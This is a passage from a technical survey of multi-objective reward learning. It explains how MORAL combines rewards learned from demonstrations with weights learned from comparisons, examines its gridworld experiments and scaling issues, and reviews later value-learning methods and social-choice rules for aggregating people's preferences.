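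KL(π ‖ pᵢ) = E_π[Σ log π(a | s)] − E_π[Rᵢ(τ)] + log Zᵢ

Multiply this by wᵢ and add up the results for all the demonstrators. If the weights add up to 1, then

Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ pᵢ) = constant − (E_π[Σ wᵢRᵢ(τ)] + entropy of π)

Maximising the weighted reward plus entropy therefore minimises the weighted sum of divergences. If the agent could choose any distribution over paths, the best one would be the weighted geometric mean of the demonstrators' distributions, rescaled to add up to 1:

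p(τ) ∝ p₁(τ)^w₁ × p₂(τ)^w₂ × …

Suppose there is one state with two actions. The first demonstrator chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the second with (0.2, 0.8), and both have a weight of 0.5. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing both by their sum gives the policy (0.6, 0.4). Its average divergence from the two demonstrators is 0.347, slightly lower than the 0.352 for the ordinary average of the two policies, (0.55, 0.45). The geometric mean is closer to the first demonstrator, who chooses more consistently.

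The experiments do not quite match the theorem, which requires the entropy bonus to have a weight of 1. Peschl and colleagues used 0.25, which in the example would raise the probability of the first action from 60% to 84%. MORAL's average weights also need not add up to 1, and a programmed reward does not come from any demonstrator. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the type of compromise MORAL makes, not as predicting its behaviour.

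Peschl derives a safety property from the same formula. If every demonstrator is sufficiently unlikely to produce certain bad outcomes, the combined policy will be unlikely to produce them too, whatever the weights. How low those probabilities must be depends on how much the demonstrators disagree about everything else. Suppose each of two demonstrators nearly always takes a favourite action, takes the other's favourite once in a million times, and breaks a vase 1% of the time. With equal weights, the geometric means are about 0.001 for each favourite and 0.01 for the vase, so the combined policy breaks the vase 83% of the time. This happens because each demonstrator avoids the other's favourite action much more strongly than it avoids breaking the vase.

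### Saving workers and fighting a fire

The first experiment, Emergency, again uses the burning warehouse, now a 6 × 6 grid with six lost workers and a fire extinguisher. The demonstrations showed only how to save workers, and the programmed reward covered only time spent at the extinguisher. A simulated judge preferred the run that saved more workers and broke ties in favor of more time spent on the fire. The table gives averages over three training runs.

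| Method | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent on the fire, out of 75 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 |
| Learning from comparisons alone | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 |

The second method is deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. It fits a single neural network reward to the comparisons. In this test it had to learn from the answers that both goals mattered, while MORAL started with a programmed reward for one and a reward learned from demonstrations for the other. Demonstrations also take human effort in practice, which the count of 25 questions leaves out. Peschl advises caution in interpreting the comparison, and left out the ensemble of networks that the original method uses to choose questions. Christiano's method did get more training, 12 million steps against 6 or 9 million for MORAL including AIRL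 (the paper gives two different figures for MORAL's second stage). The experiment shows that MORAL makes good use of its extra information, but not how the two methods would compare with equal information.

Setting the weights by hand is a fairer comparison, because it uses the same two rewards. With a weight of about 0.2 on the fire reward, the agent saved everyone and spent the rest of its time on the fire. At 0.15 or below it spent much less time on the fire, and at 0.25 or above it no longer saved every worker. Finding the right value meant training a separate policy for each candidate, and a new set of demonstrations could change the scale of the AIRL reward and make the old value useless. MORAL came close to the best trade-off with 25 answers in a single training run. With 10 answers the agent spent much less time on the fire, and with 5 it mainly saved people.

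Randomly chosen pairs worked about as well here as the ones MORAL chose. When Peschl multiplied the fire reward by ten, MORAL's questions did better than random ones, though its results varied more from run to run. Replacing 30% of the answers with random choices did not significantly change MORAL's average performance, but again made the results more variable.

### Deliveries, people, pollution and vases

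The second experiment, Delivery, has more goals than the agent can complete. A 16 × 16 grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 polluted tiles and 8 vases, which break if the agent steps on them. Each episode lasts 50 steps. Two simulated demonstrators provided 1,000 demonstrations each. One helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. The programmed reward was 1 for each delivery.

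The simulated judge had a target ratio for the three tasks and preferred the run that came closer to it. Peschl tried every target ratio made from the numbers 1 to 3, with 25 questions for each. The resulting policies ranged from roughly two to seven people helped, two to seven tiles cleaned and three to six packages delivered. For a target ratio of 1:2:3 between helping, delivering and cleaning, one agent helped about 3 people, delivered 5 packages and cleaned 7 tiles. This is good evidence that a few comparisons can steer the agent towards different compromises. However, the judge compared only proportions, so it would rate one of each task as highly as five of each, and the agent's incentive to do more came from the rewards rather than the judge's answers.

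Peschl and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the target and achieved proportions. An agent that divided its work 45%, 33% and 22% when the judge wanted equal shares would have a mismatch of about 0.04. Increasing the number of questions from 5 to 10 halved MORAL's average mismatch, but going from 25 to 50 reduced it only slightly. With very few questions, choosing them at random worked better than MORAL, but with more than 10, MORAL's mismatch was less than half that of random questions. Random questions did no better with 50 answers than with 25.

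Unreliable answers did more harm in Delivery than in Emergency. The mismatch rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random, then more slowly as that share grew. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL's questions gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions did with perfect answers.

In another test, a hostile judge always preferred the run that broke more vases. MORAL used only the two learned rewards. Over three training runs, the agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards penalise breaking vases, and since weights can't be negative, the judge's answers can't turn either penalty into a bonus. Peschl therefore describes the separation between learning rewards and weighing them as a safety mechanism. The programmed delivery reward doesn't depend on vases, and when it was included, agents that gave it more weight broke more vases.

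The same restriction prevents a well-meaning judge from correcting a fault that all the demonstrators share. If both demonstrators had broken vases freely, the agent could not have learned to avoid them, however many comparisons the judge answered.

Peschl and colleagues again tested MORAL against learning from comparisons alone, this time with 5,000 questions. The comparison-only method learned the rough balance between the tasks but did less of each. It also often failed to avoid vases, partly because the questions rarely included runs that avoided them. This test was more uneven than the one in Emergency, because the judge preferred whichever run came closer to the results MORAL had already achieved. A run that outperformed MORAL on every task would have lost to one that matched it, so the judge's choices did not reward doing better than MORAL.

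Comparing MORAL with agents trained on the true rewards for helping and cleaning is a better test of the quality of the AIRL rewards. MORAL achieved a similar range of compromises but completed slightly fewer tasks. It also broke far fewer vases, but the other agents' rewards did not include vases.

### Shaping in the comparisons

Potential shaping does not affect which policy is best for a weighted sum, but it can affect what MORAL learns from the comparisons. Peschl and colleagues leave AIRL's shaping term h in the rewards. With a discount factor close to 1, shaping adds about h(s_T) − h(s₀) to the total reward of a run from state s₀ to state s_T. This amount cancels when the two runs being compared have the same start and end states, but it may not cancel in Delivery, which places the agent and all the objects at random at the start of each episode.

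Suppose the agent starts one run near a crowd and helps five people, and starts another in an empty corner and helps three. If h is the value function, as in AIRL's recovery proof, it might be 6 at the start of the first run and 3 at the start of the second. Ignoring the end states, the learned totals for helping are 5 − 6 = −1 and 3 − 3 = 0. A judge who cares about helping people would prefer the first run. But the learned total for helping is lower in that run, so this answer would lead MORAL to give helping less weight.

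Asking the judge more questions would not necessarily average this error out. Runs with a good start usually have better outcomes, so the judge tends to prefer the runs whose totals the shaping reduces most. MORAL still matched most of the target ratios in Delivery, so the effect was evidently too small there to ruin the weights.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a type of shaping that would not cause this problem. Its potential is zero in every terminal state and "k-initial", meaning it has the same value k in every starting state. Shaping then subtracts k from the total of every complete run, so k cancels when two runs are compared, if discounting is consistent. AIRL imposes neither condition on h. A developer could remove the error caused by different starting states by showing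 the judge only pairs of runs with the same start.

### The problem with the normaliser

MORAL divides each learned reward by the return of its imitation policy to put the rewards on a similar scale. But this return depends on the unknown constant in an AIRL reward. Suppose an imitation policy earns a total of 10 over 50 steps. Subtracting 0.18 from the reward at every step would not change the best policy in episodes of fixed length, but it would reduce the total to 1. Dividing by 1 instead of 10 would then make the differences between normalised rewards ten times as large.

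This problem would remain even with perfect training. At exact equilibrium, f equals log π_E, so the imitation policy's return is the average total of log π_E, and the absolute value of that return is the demonstrator's entropy. Consistent people have low entropy, so dividing by it makes their rewards larger, although their consistency already gives them more influence.

This effect can be large. The learned gap between the routes is 4.6 for the walker's colleague, with an entropy of 0.056, and 1.0 for the walker, with an entropy of 0.58. Normalisation raises the gaps to 82 and 1.7, so his preference counts 48 times as much as hers instead of 4.6 times.

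The judge's answers can correct the imbalance, because MORAL learns the weights after normalising. But here her weight would have to be 48 times his for them to have equal influence. The starting distribution puts only about 1.3% probability on weights that favour her at least this strongly, so a short series of questions might not be enough.

The scale of the rewards also determines how much the method learns from each answer. If one run is ahead by 1 in weighted reward, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers it. If it is ahead by 5, the chance is over 99%, and a single mistaken answer can nearly rule out the correct weights. Peschl found that AIRL's rewards were larger with fewer demonstrations and varied greatly between training runs on the same small data set. He suggests multiplying the normalised rewards by a constant to control the speed of learning, but the developer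 would have to choose the constant.

### Frozen rewards and simulated people

MORAL trains a new policy on frozen rewards, so its experiments also test reoptimisation in the original environment. In Delivery, Peschl found that retrained policies performed close to the demonstrators. But this took 1,000 demonstrations per person, and the discriminators still classified about 60% of steps correctly instead of the 50% expected at equilibrium. In the warehouse, the discriminator memorised the data when it had 10 or 50 demonstrations. It took about 500 demonstrations before the discriminator could no longer identify the learner's new behaviour.

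Performance dropped overall after retraining, which Peschl and colleagues take as a sign that the rewards depended on which states the original learner had visited. MORAL cannot correct such errors by changing the weights, because each weight multiplies a whole reward. Peschl and colleagues expect that a better inverse reinforcement learning method could replace AIRL without changes to the rest of MORAL.

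In these experiments, programs trained on known rewards supplied the demonstrations and fixed rules supplied the answers, so no people took part. The simulated mistakes were independent random choices, which tend to cancel out over many questions. A real judge who repeatedly overlooked broken vases would keep shifting the weights in the same direction. Both environments are also small grids, where it is easy to see what happened in a run.

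### Who answers the questions

The two rewards in Delivery came from different demonstrators, but a single judge decided how to balance them. Peschl connects this kind of compromise to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of people's rewards if the set of achievable returns is suitably convex. The theorem supports adding rewards but does not determine the weights. It also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the environment works. If their beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy may have to shift influence over time towards the people whose predictions turn out to be right.

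Peschl mentions voting as a possible alternative to a single judge, but MORAL has no voting rule. If several people took turns answering, the method would treat their disagreements as one person's random mistakes. The learned weights would tend to fall somewhere between their views, and whoever answered the most questions would have more influence.

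## Later methods for learning several values and their weights

MORAL learns rewards from demonstrations and their weights from comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, swap these two data sources. They start with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability for drivers. Experts compare runs of behaviour on one value at a time, and a neural network learns a reward for that value from the comparisons. The method then infers each person's weights from that person's behaviour.

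They gave up demonstrations for the first stage because optimal behaviour shows only which option is best. If someone always picks the first of three routes, we can't tell how the other two compare. That comparison matters when several values are combined, because the best compromise may be second best on each of them.

### Asking how much better

An ordinary comparison says which run is better, which leaves the scale of the reward uncertain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for a number between 0 and 1 instead:

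y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the two runs' total rewards under one value. In the paper's example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The right answers for the city route are 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. The log-odds of these answers equal the differences between the two routes' rewards, 0.3 and −0.8.

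If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. As in the flight example, the choice depends on the units. If the efficiency scores were doubled, the driver would go through the city.

Few people could tell a y of 0.57 from one of 0.60, so the paper suggests asking them to rate each run and putting the ratings into the formula. The questionnaire then sets the scale, since two ratings can differ by at most 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and by at most 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Using the same scale for every value makes the values comparable, but only by convention. Comparing runs of different lengths also determines the unknown constant.

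The second stage fits the weights with the older form of maximum entropy IRL, which has no discriminator. If a person acts more consistently than the model assumes, all their fitted weights grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay correct. This solves the scale problem when comparing one person's values with each other, but not when comparing values across people.

The first test was a simulated fire with 1,200 states and two values, professionalism and "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. For a firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the method estimated 0.201 and 0.800, and its estimates for the other five firefighters were as close. The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values, sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These estimates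 still reproduced the driver's routes exactly and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen routes.

The weights were wrong because fast roads in this network also save fuel, so efficiency and sustainability favour the same routes. The error matters only when the two values favour different routes, for instance when a new road is fast but wasteful. The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers gave the algorithm each simulated person's exact policy instead of a limited record of behaviour, and the firefighters followed the maximum entropy model that the algorithm assumes.

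### Finding groups of people

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, drop demonstrations altogether. The values still have names, and everyone is assumed to understand them in nearly the same way. For each pair of runs, a person says which is better by each value and which is better overall. Their algorithm, SVSL-P, makes a first guess from a fixed set of answers and then repeats four steps:

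1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall answers.
2. Adjust the shared rewards and each group's weights to fit the answers, giving priority to those about single values.
3. Train a policy that takes the weights as an input, so that one network can act for every group.
4. Ask people about new runs by the current policy.

More groups fit people better but may differ only trivially. The algorithm therefore tries to minimise

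(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the share of people's overall answers that their group's weights predict. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree.

The tests used 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights and 28 simulated car drivers with 14 sets. The drivers' values were achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. PbMORL is an earlier method that learns several rewards from comparisons but does not identify groups, so the researchers added the grouping afterwards. "Largest loss" is how far the groups' policies fall short for the weights on which they perform worst.

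| Method | Answers predicted, firefighters | Largest loss, firefighters | Answers predicted, drivers | Largest loss, drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| Grouping from the fixed answers only | 91.5% | 46.65 | 77.1% | 18.56 |

The last row clearly shows a frozen reward failing under a new policy. The firefighters' rewards predicted over nine-tenths of the answers, yet policies trained on them were useless. Asking about the new policy's own behaviour fixed this, but it took so many questions that only simulated people could answer them. With the published settings, SVSL-P requires the 15 firefighters to compare about 1.3 million pairs of runs, or 88,000 each, with three judgements per pair. MORAL needed 25 answers in its first experiment, though it had rewards to start from.

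SVSL-P needs a record of who gave each answer, but not of which group each person belongs to. It sorted the 28 drivers into four to six groups, so some drivers share a policy with people whose weights differ from theirs. The scale problem also returns, because the answers no longer show how much better a run is. The training target is a probability of 0.9 whenever someone has a clear preference, however large the difference is. The methods in both papers still combine the values in a weighted sum. SVSL-P avoids weighing the groups against each other by giving each group its own policy.

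### Weights for rewards that are already known

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) set out to recover several hidden rewards at once from comparisons, but their algorithm takes those rewards as input and learns only the weights, as MORAL's second stage does. It also models the answers to the comparisons in the same way, with an added parameter for their reliability. Because the rewards are given, finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression, and the scale of the rewards is already fixed.

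Cherukuri and Lala state that the number of comparisons needed to find the weights to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, is proportional to

d log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of rewards. Halving the error would then take four times as many answers. The proof as printed supports only the much worse rate of 1/ε⁴, because it first bounds an error of size ε² and then counts the comparisons as if that error were ε. The stated rate is probably right anyway, since standard theory gives it for logistic regression.

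In the main experiment, a thermostat had three temperatures and three actions, and the simulated user weighted energy at 0.3 and comfort at 0.7. The method's average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768, a total error of 0.136, which is hardly better than the 0.139 of plain logistic regression. The method adds a range of plausible weights, found by repeating the regression on different subsets of the answers, and a policy for each. That range expresses uncertainty about a single set of weights. Like MORAL, the method would blend the views of several people who answered without labels, and it cannot find compromises that no weighted sum selects.

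### When people decline to choose

The methods so far assume that people can always say which of two runs is better, or that they are equally good. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a fourth answer, "incomparable", for runs that are each better in some respect. These cases show where the objectives conflict, though researchers often discard them as noise.

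Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's lead on two objectives. The model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\| / √2 + β |

The parameters α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the person calls a run that leads by 3 on both objectives "better" with 88% probability. If the run leads by 3 on one objective and trails by 3 on the other, the person answers "incomparable" with 95% probability. A model with equal weights and only two answers would give each answer a 50% probability in the second case, the same as for two identical runs.

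This approach learns several rewards without assuming that the person has already weighed them, but the learning is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases gives a convex loss, which would have guaranteed that training finds the best fit. "Incomparable" has to be likely when either run does much better on one objective, and unlikely when the runs are equal, midway between those cases. Their error bound includes a part that more data does not remove. The method also requires the number of objectives as an input, and it produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies from which someone must still choose.

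### Several rewards in language models

Developers of language models face the scale problem whenever they add rewards together. *FLOORA* (2026) describes a model for architectural design, trained on a learned reward with no upper limit and on automatic checks that score between 0 and 1. Without normalisation, the learned reward grew far larger than the check scores, and the designs were substantially worse on geometry and function. Moderate normalisation fixed this in a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

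One way to normalise rewards is to compare each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose four answers have preference scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and only the first two pass a factual check worth 1 point. The plain sum puts the fourth answer first, and the check doesn't change the ranking. If we first rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group, the totals are −0.34, 0.55, −0.55 and 0.34, and the second answer ranks first. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies this method, called GDPO, to an image generator. Training on either of its two rewards alone lowered the score on the other. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and a score for human preference by 3.5%.

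Rescaling within a group can make a trivial difference count as much as a large one. If the preference scores were 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, the totals would be the same. Someone must also still choose the weights. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises two bonus rewards in a similar way and then multiplies each by 0.1, a number the researchers set by hand.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) learns the weights instead. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for particular behaviours, selected from a rubric of 329. The model to be trained scores answers on these behaviours and also ranks the answers using a written constitution. A linear fit to its rankings gives the weights. The weights are easy to inspect and change, but they aren't based on human comparisons. Both the constitution's author and how the model tends to interpret it influence the weights.

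Other researchers make the reward depend on the user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reviews methods that describe each user u by a few numbers. In the simplest form,

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where the features φ of a prompt x and answer y are shared, and only the weights w_u are personal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives demonstrators the same structure, with shared features and private weights. In language models the features are usually learned, so they need not correspond to anything a person would call a value. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tries to make them legible by building each user's reward from a small number of specialised reward models. A developer could train a separate policy on each user's reward, or use the reward to pick among answers from one shared model.

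*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models struggled to pick which of two answers better suited a particular user when the answers were otherwise equally good.

### Whose comparisons decide the weights

If an AI system can act differently for each person, everyone can have their own weights. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) take this approach with robots in *LEMUR*. They learn one reward from each teacher's comparisons and train a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. Each person picks the policy they like best, and the method never learns the weights from feedback. In four simulated environments, LEMUR came closer to the results of training on the true rewards than the methods it was compared with did.

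Leaving the choice to users respects their disagreements and lets them correct a system that has misjudged them. But many decisions are shared. A firefighting robot, for example, can follow only one policy in a burning building, even if the people inside would choose different ones.

The simplest rule for shared decisions is to average people's weights. If nine people care only about the first of two goals and a tenth person cares only about the second, the average weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

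| Policy | Return to each of the nine | Return to the tenth | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the first goal | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Pursue both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging selects the first policy. The best argument for averaging is that someone who did not know which of the ten people they would be would expect 9 from the first policy and only 8 from the second. But the tenth person does know which person they are, and under the first policy they get nothing so that the others can have slightly more.

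Maximising the return of the worst-off person selects the second policy. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, applies this rule to groups by sorting people by their preferences and training one policy for whichever group that policy serves worst. The rule's advantage is that it prevents a majority from sacrificing a minority for a small gain. The main objection is that it accepts any loss to the majority for a small gain to the minority. If one policy gave the nine people a return of 10 each and the tenth a return of 1, and another gave everyone 2, the rule would choose the other policy, and the nine would each lose 8 so that the tenth could gain 1. With groups, the result also depends on how the algorithm divides people, and SVSL-P found a different number of groups from one run to the next.

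Both rules require comparing one person's returns with another's, and learned rewards do not allow that comparison. Voting needs only each person's ranking, so the scale and constant of each person's reward do not matter. But majorities can be inconsistent. For example, one person may rank helping above delivering above cleaning, a second delivering above cleaning above helping, and a third cleaning above helping above delivering. Two of the three then prefer helping to delivering, two prefer delivering to cleaning, and two prefer cleaning to helping.

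The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always decides. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later showed that any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can be compared between people. AIRL and its successors do not provide that comparison, so more accurate rewards would not remove the problem.

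Taking the median of people's preferred weights works well when there are only two rewards. Each person's ideal is then a single number, the weight on the first reward, and the result never improves for them as the chosen weight moves further from that ideal. If three people want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3. No other weight would beat it in a majority vote, and nobody gains by lying. With averaging, the result would be 0.47, and the person who wants 0.3 could lower it to 0.37 by claiming to want 0. With three or more rewards, the weights no longer lie on a line, and these guarantees do not hold in general.
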